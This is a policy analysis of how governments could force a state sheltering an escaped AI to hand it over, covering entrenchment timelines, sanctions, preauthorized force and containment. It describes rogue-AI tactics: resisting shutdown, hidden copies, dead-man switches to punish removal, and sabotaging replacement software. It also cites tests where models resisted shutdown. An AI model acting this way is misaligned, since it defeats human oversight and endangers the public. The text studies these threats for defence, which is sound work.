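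An AI that can write software or analyze intelligence is useful as soon as a host's staff can give it work. In October 2026, Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the American defense software company Palantir, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If those people worked ten eight-hour days each, AI has cut 4,000 hours of work to four. Palantir sells the software, so Sankar has a reason to make the gain sound large, but a host at war would hesitate to give up even a far smaller one.

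Officials would have a personal stake in keeping the AI from the day they approved sheltering it, because giving it up would mean admitting a mistake. That stake would grow if the AI made them money or helped them watch their rivals. There is little evidence about this for AI, but Qaddafi's fear that the Lockerbie trial would undermine his regime shows how leaders' worries about their own power can delay a settlement.

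An AI's ability to punish a government for removing it depends on which systems it can reach. An AI with access to a country's networks might break into its banks or power companies within days. Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which AI systems deceived people and resisted being shut down. But to punish removal, an AI would need something that kept working afterward, such as a hidden copy or a program that causes damage unless it receives a regular signal. None of the copying experiments tested this. A bluff might be enough to frighten some governments, but others would hurry to remove the AI before it could carry out the threat.

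Essential systems take longer to come to rely on the AI, and their reliance is the only one of the four reasons for which there is evidence from a government trying to give up an AI.

### The Pentagon's replacement of Claude

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. An official admitted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly, because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialized government work. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars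 Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day, and the Pentagon kept using Claude in combat after declaring its maker a risk to national security. Futurism's *Killer Claude* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon used Claude to select targets in Iran hours after the White House announced the ban. Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting. McNamee reported for the Australian outlet Capital Brief that two sources had told the Washington Post the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready.

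A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that removing one model and installing another was simple, and the magazine's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* puts the time at minutes. Changing everything around the model took more work. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters in March that Palantir had used Claude to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. Security officials also had to approve each replacement, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Staff who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong had to learn another model's weaknesses.

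On March 17, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some users moved much faster. Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But in June, the Pentagon was still testing possible replacements for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

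Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, estimated that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models by September 10, as quoted by Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael also said that Maven had switched months earlier. On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was in several systems, according to a Korean account of the BBC's report, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Sankar said a few days later that the change had no operational impact. Michael and Sankar both had reason to describe a smooth transition, and there is no independent measure of how much it disrupted the Pentagon's work.

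Replacing Claude took a little over seven months from Trump's order. The Pentagon had come to depend on it within about 15 months at most, since Anthropic met the requirements for classified work only in late 2024. The dependence may have formed much sooner, but nobody recorded when Claude first became hard to replace.

### What it would cost to switch off at once

The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude while continuing to use it. It could have stopped on the first day and accepted the loss, and a host facing an ultimatum would have the same choice. In such cases, a dependent host can still comply, but it loses more by doing so, and how much more depends heavily on whether there is a substitute.

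Suppose an AI is worth $50 million a month to its host. If the host switches it off at once and a replacement restores the benefit steadily over seven months, the host loses half of seven months' benefit:

½ × 7 × $50 million = $175 million.

If there is no substitute and the AI would have stayed useful for two years, giving it up costs the host 24 months × $50 million, or $1.2 billion. That is almost seven times as much for the same AI.

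The Pentagon had several substitutes. Sankar named models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron. A host under sanctions might not be able to buy the leading commercial models, but it could download open-weight ones. If it lost the sheltered AI, its lasting loss would be the difference between that AI and the best model it could still get.

### Chinese models in American companies

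In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned that American companies risked becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword to the joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published, they say that replacing AI models "can take months of work." They give figures of several years and billions of dollars for replacing network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, for which Congress set up a $5 billion program. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarizes the warning as if those figures applied to removing established AI models.

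The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It told investigators that it expected to need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could give up most of the others almost immediately. The Pentagon's experience was similar, with some users changing within weeks and a few deeply integrated systems taking much longer. A host state might therefore refuse to give up an AI because of only one or two uses. If other states knew which uses these were, they could offer to help the host replace the AI in them.

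The chairmen's point that the models are hard to find is stronger. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing its origin. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only because an independent developer identified the underlying model. If the host's ministries adapted a sheltered AI's weights, the government might lose track of where the weights were.

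### What carries over to a sheltered AI

Both cases concern ordinary products, which did nothing to prevent their own replacement, but a sheltered AI might try to make itself indispensable. If staff asked it to write the software that connects it to their systems, it could make that software incompatible with other models. The two cases may therefore understate how long removal would take.

They may also overstate how long dependence takes to form. If a technician can replace one model with another in minutes, a host that already used AI throughout its government could install the sheltered one just as quickly. Its staff could keep the workflows and habits they had developed with an ordinary product. But the host could also switch back to the old model, unless the new one had taken on work that the old one could not do. In the first weeks, the host would probably come to depend on AI in general,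 so it could give up this particular system and keep using AI.

Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AIs by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in critical infrastructure. A system that resists shutdown but has little ability or access is only a "nuisance rogue". A host state can embed even a modestly capable AI more deeply by connecting it to the tax office or power grid. That AI could become hard to remove even though it could never have broken into those systems itself. A highly capable AI might be hard to remove even with few connections, because it could retaliate.

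*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a deeper kind of dependence that requires no hostile AI. It argues that economies and states serve people largely because they need people's work. If AI does that work better, organizations that insist on close human oversight fall behind competitors that do not. Companies and individuals also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, leaving fewer people able to take the work back. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures could reinforce one another until people permanently lost their influence.

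This argument explains how a host might become unable to manage without AI, but the process would probably take years, like the "slow capture" that Gruetzemacher describes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption could fail for a sheltered AI, because its developer would no longer be improving it. Gradual disempowerment would matter more in a short crisis if the host had already come to rely heavily on ordinary AI. It might then have nobody left who could do the work without AI when foreign governments demanded a shutdown.

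### Why a host might not want to keep it

A government might also conclude that a powerful system that had escaped its developer could escape again. The Pentagon was willing to give up a model it used in war because it objected to Anthropic's limits on the model. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), it said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command." A government that feels this way about a contractor might feel more strongly about an AI with its own aims. The parallel is imperfect, however, since the Pentagon wanted a model with fewer restrictions. A host might welcome an AI that did whatever its generals asked, and notice the danger only when the AI stopped obeying them.

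A cautious host could keep the AI on machines with no outside connection. IANS describes a Chinese military project that called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet, so governments already regard this as practical. Isolation would make it much harder for the AI to spread or to punish the host for removing it, but would also make the AI less useful. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. This is one person's impression, but a twelvefold difference would tempt a host to loosen the restrictions. Even an isolated AI could become important to the host's army or intelligence service, which would give the host a reason to refuse to remove it.

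The host could also trade the AI for money, security guarantees or an end to sanctions. Trading early might be wise, because the AI would lose value as other developers released better models. One reason Michael gave for the Pentagon not to rely on a single model was that the leading model might change every month. An AI that could improve itself on the host's hardware would lose value more slowly, so its host would have less reason to trade it.

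### What al-Qaeda was worth to the Taliban

The Taliban's refusal to give up bin Laden shows that a host's choice may not follow from such calculations. The Taliban did benefit from al-Qaeda. The American commission that investigated the September 11 attacks cited an estimate that al-Qaeda paid them $10 million to $20 million a year, a large sum for a government funded mainly by taxes on trade and opium. Al-Qaeda also supplied perhaps several hundred to 2,000 foreign fighters for the war against the Northern Alliance, the Taliban's main Afghan opponents. On September 9, 2001, two al-Qaeda agents killed the Alliance's commander, Ahmad Shah Massoud.

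The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, reportedly told bin Laden to stop giving provocative interviews, but bin Laden continued. According to Saudi Arabia's intelligence chief, Prince Turki al-Faisal, Omar agreed in principle to hand bin Laden over in June 1998, about two years after bin Laden reached Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda's help during that time had apparently not ruled out a deal. Omar refused that September, after the embassy bombings and the American missile strikes that followed.

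Even by the higher estimate, al-Qaeda paid the Taliban only about $100 million over five years. That money and al-Qaeda's fighters might explain why the Taliban put up with sanctions, but they were worth far less than control of the country, which the Taliban lost in 2001. Less than three weeks before the American bombing began, a council of Afghan clerics recommended asking bin Laden to leave, but Omar still did not expel him. Loyalty to a fellow Muslim, Omar's prestige, and doubt that Washington would be satisfied with bin Laden alone probably mattered more than al-Qaeda's help. A government that had publicly defended its AI against foreign threats might refuse to give it up out of similar pride and suspicion, even if its ministries could easily manage without it.

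## What pressure can still achieve after a week, three months and two years

Nobody has measured response time and entrenchment time in the same crisis, but an invented example can show how the two combine and which uncertain numbers matter most.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a middle-sized state has 10,000 accelerators in one data center, but no nuclear weapons and no chip industry. It takes in a capable AI whose weights fill one terabyte, so the data center can run 625 copies on the first day. Both clocks start when the AI arrives. Persuasion works in time if

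detection + attribution + authorization + pressure + compliance < entrenchment time.

Governments can make the demand while they seek authority for sanctions or force, so it adds no time. The table gives three possible lengths in days for each stage.

| Stage | Fast | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 12 | 210 |
| Attribution | 1 | 21 | 90 |
| Authorization | 2 | 14 | 150 |
| Pressure | 14 | 60 | 890 |
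| Compliance | 2 | 9 | 210 |
| Response time | 21 | 116 | 1,550 |

The numbers are illustrative, but several have rough precedents. OpenAI took 12 days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident. The slow figure for pressure is the average length of a sanctions case in the TIES dataset. The fast column assumes that other governments have prepared and that the host state gives in a little sooner than Syria did.

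The AI might entrench itself within a week by starting a hidden copy on hardware outside the host's control. It might take 180 days if it first needed the host's ministries to rely on it, or 730 days if the host kept the AI isolated and kept its own old software working.

The host's own precautions could explain much of that difference. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incidents in which AI agents exceeded what their operators had approved. In 20 of them, the agent's surroundings allowed the unapproved action to take effect. A host that blocked outgoing connections on the first day might therefore prevent the fastest kind of entrenchment. But these incidents probably make barriers look weaker than they are, because people are less likely to report an attempt that a barrier stopped.

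| Response time | Entrenchment in 7 days | Entrenchment in 180 days | Entrenchment in 730 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 14 days late | 159 days to spare | 709 days to spare |
| 116 days | 109 days late | 64 days to spare | 614 days to spare |
| 1,550 days | 1,543 days late | 1,370 days late | 820 days late |

Pressure works in time in four of the nine combinations. This doesn't mean it has a four-in-nine chance of working, because the combinations are not equally likely. A frightening AI might make other governments act faster, but it would probably also entrench itself sooner.

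Of the five stages, pressure affects the total response time most. Cutting it from 890 days to 14 shortens the slow response from 1,550 days to 674, which is fast enough if entrenchment takes two years. But the middling response has only 64 days to spare against middling entrenchment, so a slow result at any one stage would make it fail. Even slow attribution, the stage with the smallest range, would make it five days late.

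Force could replace the last two stages. If other states prepared their aircraft while waiting for authority and bombed the data center as soon as they had it, the middling response would take 47 days instead of 116.

No response in the table is fast enough if entrenchment takes only a week. What counts as entrenchment therefore matters even more than how long the host resists. Other states may have lost before they know there is a crisis if a single hidden copy abroad counts as failure, but they may have years if they only need to stop the AI from growing.

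### Three goals with different deadlines

Other states might want to destroy every copy of the AI, remove most of its computing power, or prevent it from gaining more. In the example, these goals become harder at very different rates.

| Goal | After one week | After three months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy every copy | Possible only if the weights never left the host's control | Unlikely, and hard to prove | Very unlikely, and harder to prove |
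| Remove most of its computing power | Possible by shutting down or striking one site | Possible if the host has not hidden many accelerators | Possible, but civilians may depend on the site |
| Prevent growth | Possible if all major chip suppliers cooperate | Possible on the same condition | Possible on the same condition, with the host far behind other states |

The AI's weights could leave the data center within minutes, so by the first afternoon other states could have lost the chance to destroy every copy. Yet almost all the AI's computing power would still be in one building.

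In Gruetzemacher's terms, removing the AI's computing power and preventing its growth are forms of containment, which can succeed even if the AI survives. Destroying every copy would be the surest form of neutralization.

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into classes by how much damage they do. The mildest measures disrupt at most a single data center. The next class closes networks or groups of data centers, and the most severe shuts down power and other critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher suggests using a measure only when the incident threatens roughly as much harm as the measure would cause.

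In that scheme, containment probably does much more harm once an AI spreads beyond one data center, because the AI is unlikely to stop at two or three. While the sheltered AI runs at a single site, other states can contain it with the least physical damage, although attacking a foreign data center would still have serious political consequences. If the AI spreads, they might have to disrupt networks that millions of people use.

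Containment would also have to last as long as any copy survived. Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing the network and computing equipment could give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but considers it unlikely that anyone would do this without a near-existential disaster. So other states would probably have to police the host for years.

### What "hand it over" means when the AI can be copied

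A host state can hand over the AI's files and still keep a copy. Deciding which copies a demand for handover covers is also difficult, because people can disagree about whether a copy is the same AI.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, examine this problem because a court that wants to deter an AI has to know which AI to punish. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, and the law should treat the twins as two agents. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, no matter which, Anna can confess and take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law should treat them as one agent.

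The same problem would arise if the host surrendered the 625 copies in its data center while another copy ran abroad. If all the copies shared the same goals, the AI might lose little that it cared about. But if one copy had spent three months working for the tax office while another broke into foreign banks, their different instructions and memories might have led them to develop different goals. The host could argue that only the copy that broke into the banks had done anything wrong.

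Arbel and colleagues point out that a copy of an AI may include only the weights, or also its instructions and its record of past conversations. They doubt that the agent has always escaped when its weights have, since the agent may also consist of its memory or a group of cooperating programs. Other states would still have reason to worry, because the same weights with new instructions could be just as capable. They could learn from the weights what the AI could do, but might need its memories to learn what it had done and planned.

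The host could also retrain the model a little every week, rename it, and eventually announce that the original no longer existed. Arbel and colleagues compare this kind of case to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals remain. A demand for deletion would therefore have to cover modified versions as well as exact copies.

Other states might do better to demand things they could count. An AI needs computing power to run, whatever its goals, so Arbel and colleagues see control over resources as a way to influence its behavior. If the host gave up 8,000 of its 10,000 accelerators, it could run 125 copies of this model instead of 625. Inspectors could verify the handover without deciding whether two copies were the same AI, though they would still have to look for undeclared hardware.

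An offer to preserve one copy might also make the AI less likely to resist. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. This suggests that some models treat a surviving copy as a kind of survival. But storing a copy offline would mean giving up the goal of destroying every copy, and the offer would work as an incentive only if the AI regarded the stored copy as itself.

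### After one week

In the middling case, other states would not yet have detected the AI. If they had, a private demand would be most likely to work in these first days, because the host's ministries would have had little time to become dependent on the AI and its leaders might not have publicly defended the decision to shelter it. Other states could first ask for something small, such as cutting the data center's outside connections while investigators checked the evidence. The host could do that within hours and reverse it if the accusation proved false.

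Governments could begin financial sanctions within days if they had already prepared them. This would show resolve, but most of the economic damage would come later, so at first the host would respond mainly to the losses it expected.

A chip embargo could stop new accelerators from arriving without anyone entering the host's territory, but it would not affect the 10,000 already installed. Other states would also need China to take part, because a host cut off by Western suppliers could try to buy Chinese chips instead. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that runs on the company's own Ascend chips and has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

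Force could remove nearly all of the AI's computing power at this point. Amazon reported that Iranian drone strikes on its data centers caused structural damage, power failures, and water damage from putting out fires, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). But the evidence would be at its weakest, and other states might bomb a government that would have agreed if asked.

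### After three months

By now the host might have moved some of its hardware. If it had put 3,000 accelerators into 30 unmarked containers, a strike on the main data center would remove only 70 percent of the AI's computing power, and the hidden accelerators could still run about 180 copies. The AI might also have spread to household devices, but these would add little. The Kimwolf network's combined power is estimated at 40 H100s. If the AI had that much in household devices and the host's accelerators were also H100s, destroying all 10,000 of the host's accelerators would remove 99.6 percent of the AI's computing power.

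After three months, a demand alone would be less likely to succeed than in the first week, because some offices would have started to rely on the AI. Other states could improve their chances by offering replacement software and a few weeks to install it. Trade sanctions would have begun to hurt some companies, but many past hosts held out for longer. An embargo would have kept the host from adding accelerators but would probably not persuade it to give up those it had.

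The host might also agree to a shutdown and then find that it can't carry it out. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes authorities that keep their legal powers, and perhaps own the hardware, but have no independent way to regain control of it. This can happen if AI agents schedule the work, defend the network and decide who may log in. Each agent may have only limited permissions, but together they can determine what the computers run.

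If the host state in the example had given the AI these jobs, an official could order it shut down and nothing would happen. Foreign engineers, or a technician who could still reach a manual power switch, might then achieve more than further sanctions.

Force might also do more harm to civilians by this point. The strikes on Amazon's data centers disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). A host could use such harm to win sympathy abroad, and might give its banks space in the AI's data center for that reason.

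### After two years

An embargo would have its largest effect after two years, because the rest of the world would have kept adding computing power. If the example's 10,000 accelerators were H100s, they would start as less than 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and Epoch AI also finds that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

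Suppose both figures are right and the growth continues. If the stock was 1 unit at the start of 2025, it was 3 at the end, an increase of 2 units. The world would then add 5 units in 2026 and 12.5 in 2027, bringing the stock to 20.5. The stock would have grown almost sevenfold in those two years, and a host stuck at 10,000 accelerators would have about one-seventh of its former share.

The AI could still do harm with a smaller share, because it could run 625 copies, or more if better software let each accelerator run more of them. The decline in its share would matter mainly because other states could use newer AI systems to find its hidden copies and defend against its attacks.

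After two years, sanctions would have had time to do serious damage, and other states could offer to lift them in exchange for a limited agreement. These states might demand regular inspections, a cap on accelerators and no connection to foreign networks. A host that would never surrender the AI might accept those terms because it could keep the services it depended on. But the coalition would have to hold together for the full two years, and Libya's experience suggests that some members would want to stop sooner.

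Bombing the data center could still disable most of the AI's computing power for a time. *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Amazon expected to need months to restore its damaged sites. A host under a chip embargo might take longer because it would struggle to replace broken accelerators. But other states might have to strike again after each repair, and by then the AI might be running hospitals or the power grid.

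### Why the last resorts are poor

If other states waited too long and the AI spread around the world, they might look for a way to attack it everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, assesses three methods that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. The paper assumes an AI that is spreading globally and threatens a catastrophe, a much worse situation than in the example, but even then none of the three methods looks reliable.

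One method is to explode nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would create a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so many data centers might survive while the surrounding power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

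Another method is to shut down the internet. Governments could try to make the large network companies withdraw the routes that carry traffic, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. Governments could instead attack the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organizations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer considers this more feasible. But other servers keep local copies of the records, so most lookups might keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could bypass the system by using numerical addresses directly.

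Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. By one count there are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with key undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic, but private cables and satellites would remain. Any of these shutdowns would at best contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove it without the internet, while hospitals, banks and emergency services struggled with the same outage.

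The remaining method is to fight the AI with other AI tools. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread through computers and use up the resources the rogue AI needed, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would track it down and delete it. These seem more promising than the other methods, but nobody has shown that they would work. A tool with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might escape control, and restricting it tightly might make it lose. The hunter's main advantage would be access to whole data centers while its target had to find hardware wherever it could, but a sheltered AI would also have a data center unless other states had already disabled it.

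Vermeer concludes that cutting power to a data center or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse when authorities can identify specific targets. In the example, other states can identify the target as long as most of the AI's computing power stays in one building. That makes early, limited measures more valuable, even if they leave some copies intact, because disconnecting one site or halting chip deliveries does far less harm than anything that might work against an AI spread around the world. Governments could use more of these measures in time if they had agreed on them beforehand.

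## Authority, sanctions and technical measures arranged in advance

Preauthorization means deciding before a crisis who may take which action, and on what evidence. Governments choose a trigger, such as an inspector's finding or an attack, and agree on the response. The Security Council could suspend its sanctions on Libya within hours of the Lockerbie suspects' arrival because it had set the conditions in advance.

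In the middle version of the earlier example, other states spend 14 of 116 days obtaining authority. If they already had it, the response would still take 102 days. They would save more time if the host, knowing the penalty and expecting to suffer it, gave in sooner. If the pressure stage also fell from 60 days to 14, the response would take 56 days. Even with slow attribution, it would then take only 125 days, well within the 180 days the AI needs to entrench itself.

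A government that knew the penalty might also refuse to take in the AI. States may find it easier to agree before a crisis, when none of them knows whether the host will be an ally. But a government that expected to be a host would have good reason to stay out of the agreement.

| Form | What governments decide beforehand | Stage it mainly shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Standing authority for force | Who may order an attack, and against whom | Authorization |
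| Delegation | Which official may act without asking again | Authorization |
| Automatic sanctions | Which penalties begin unless somebody stops them | Authorization |
| Declared policy | How they will treat a host | Demand and pressure |
| Treaty terms | Which inspections and attacks they will accept | Attribution and authorization |
| Circuit breakers | Which readings cut off a machine or network | None, but they buy time for all the others |
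| Warning levels and reporting rules | Which signs must reach whom, and by when | Detection |

### Standing authority to use force

The U.S. Congress passed the *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) three days after the September 11 attacks, and President George W. Bush signed it four days later. It let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determined had planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or had "harbored such organizations or persons." The last clause put the Taliban on the same legal footing as al-Qaeda, so Bush needed no separate vote to attack a government that had not carried out the attacks. He also did not need a court or foreign body to confirm that the Taliban had harbored al-Qaeda.

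Congress passed the law in response to an attack. It became a form of preauthorization later, as presidents applied it to new enemies. In 2014, the Obama administration used it as a legal basis for fighting the Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) cites it for operations in Iraq and Syria during 2025 and for strikes on December 25, 2025, on two Islamic State sites in Nigeria, whose government had consented. Representative Thomas Massie, who wants to repeal the law, complained to The Washington Times (2025) that presidents had used it against groups that "did not even exist in 2001."

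So the law removed the authorization stage for more than two decades. But an American president may not need such a law for a single strike. According to the White House, President Trump ordered the June 2025 strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites under his constitutional powers as commander in chief. The same White House document attributes the Nigerian strikes to those powers in one paragraph and to the 2001 law in another, which suggests that the choice of legal basis made little difference. Standing authority would save more time in a long campaign, or in a country such as Germany, where parliament must approve armed deployments. Even there, the government can seek approval afterward in an emergency.

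Legislators might also refuse to grant authority in advance. In September 2001 the White House first asked for power to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. Congress limited the authority to those connected with September 11, even though the country had just suffered the deadliest terrorist attack in its history. A law about sheltered AI would have to cover an event that had not yet happened and a host that nobody could name. Once passed, such a law can also stay in force for a long time. Congress repealed its 2002 authorization for war against Iraq only in December 2025, more than 22 years after the fall of the government it targeted.

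### Delegation to commanders and officials

A head of government can also delegate authority in advance, so that others can act without waiting for approval. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) presents declassified documents showing that President Eisenhower did this with nuclear weapons. Instructions he approved in late 1959 let top commanders use them in specified emergencies. According to the Archive, the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic were among those who could respond to an attack if they could not reach the president.

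Eisenhower had signed the underlying authorization in May 1957, so officials took about two and a half years to turn it into instructions. The National Security Archive notes that, in a discussion during that period, he worried about the power spreading further down and wanted no lower commander, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, to receive it without specific presidential approval. The orders for the Atlantic, partly declassified in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required the commander to follow a set procedure to authenticate a nuclear attack on the United States and to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

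No commander ever used this authority, so it shows how governments can draft such orders but not whether the orders work. An order for an AI crisis could likewise name one official, specify the evidence needed to act and leave time to cancel. But Eisenhower was preparing for a war in which communications had failed. Leaders confronting a host state could usually talk to one another, and would be slow because they disagreed or doubted the evidence. Delegation would let the official act despite those doubts, but it would not resolve them.

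Cyber operations are a closer parallel. Under a 2012 directive, American military hackers needed agreement from several agencies before a significant attack. President Trump replaced the directive in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The Pentagon's general counsel, quoted by the technology news site MeriTalk, said the memorandum allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace." Congress did not see it for more than a year. On the day of the November 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran online influence campaigns. The operation showed that the military could use its new authority on a chosen day, but it disrupted the company only briefly.

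In August 2026 Trump extended the approach to private firms. The law firm Wiley explains in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* that vetted American security companies will be able to disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers. The Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve and oversee the operations. The program does not cover foreign governments, so it would not let a company attack a host state's data center, but it could add skilled people to a search for copies that an AI had hidden on rented or stolen machines elsewhere.

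### Sanctions that return automatically

The Security Council normally needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto to impose sanctions, so one permanent member can protect a host indefinitely. The Council found a way around this in 2015, when Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. Resolution 2231 lifted the earlier UN sanctions but included a procedure for restoring them, which diplomats called the snapback:

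1. A state that took part in the nuclear deal notifies the Council that it believes Iran has significantly failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions *lifted*. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If that resolution fails, whether through a veto or for lack of votes, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

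The procedure lets a veto restore sanctions rather than block them. Russia and China could have blocked new sanctions on Iran, but they could not stop the old ones from returning, because Britain, France or the United States could veto any resolution that continued the relief.

Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on August 28, 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran resumed negotiations, gave inspectors access and accounted for its enriched uranium, but the two sides did not reach an agreement. On September 19, a vote to continue the sanctions relief failed without a veto because only four Council members supported it. On September 26, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received only four votes. The sanctions returned on schedule at 00:00 GMT on September 28.

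The snapback worked as its drafters intended at the authorization stage, but its 30-day period is longer than the 14 days that authorization takes in the middle version of the example. Copying this procedure would therefore help mainly in the slow version, in which governments argue for 150 days. A procedure for AI could set a shorter period, though the host would then have less time to comply.

The automatic part also began very late. Iran had exceeded the deal's enrichment limits since July 2019, but the Europeans waited more than six years to act, until less than two months before their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire. The United States had tried to restore them in August 2020, but 13 of the other 14 Council members objected, mostly because it had left the deal in 2018. A preauthorized response can still stall while states decide whether to start it or argue about who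 has the right to.

The sanctions did not make Iran comply either. Iran, Russia and China declared the snapback invalid, which weakened enforcement, and Iran withdrew from a new arrangement with the inspectors. Five months after the sanctions returned, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

The Security Council would have to agree in advance that sanctions on any state sheltering an AI would begin after a notification unless it voted to stop them. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Russia and China gave up their veto over renewed sanctions on one country, Iran, which had accepted the deal. All five permanent members would now have to give up their veto for states they could not foresee, including their own allies. Willing states could set up a similar procedure for their own sanctions without the Council. It would bind fewer countries, but the freeze on Russia's reserves shows that a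 few governments can block much of a country's money when it is held in their banks.

### India's declared policy

A government can also announce what it will do. On May 10, 2025, the day the fighting between India and Pakistan stopped, Indian officials told reporters that India would regard any future act of terrorism as an act of war. Two days later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would not give in to "nuclear blackmail", and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them.

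Declaring that it will treat attackers and their sponsor alike makes India's demand permanent, so India doesn't have to begin a new round of diplomacy after each attack. Investigators also need to show only that a government supported the group responsible, not that it ordered the particular attack. A coalition could make a similar declaration about AI, for example that if a state knowingly shelters an AI, the coalition will hold that state responsible for whatever the AI does.

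Six months later, on November 10, 2025, a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. The Indian cabinet called it a terrorist attack, and police had linked members of the suspected cell to Jaish-e-Mohammed, a group based in Pakistan. But India did not strike Pakistan in the weeks that followed. The government may have thought the case against Pakistan was too weak, since the suspects included Indian citizens, or it may not have wanted another war.

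A declared policy is easy to adopt because the leader who announces it can later decide not to follow it. A leader who holds back may have been wise to do so, but this gives a future host state a reason to doubt the threat. A declaration can speed up the response of a government that already wants to act, but it cannot compel a reluctant one.

### Treaty terms for acting against a dangerous AI

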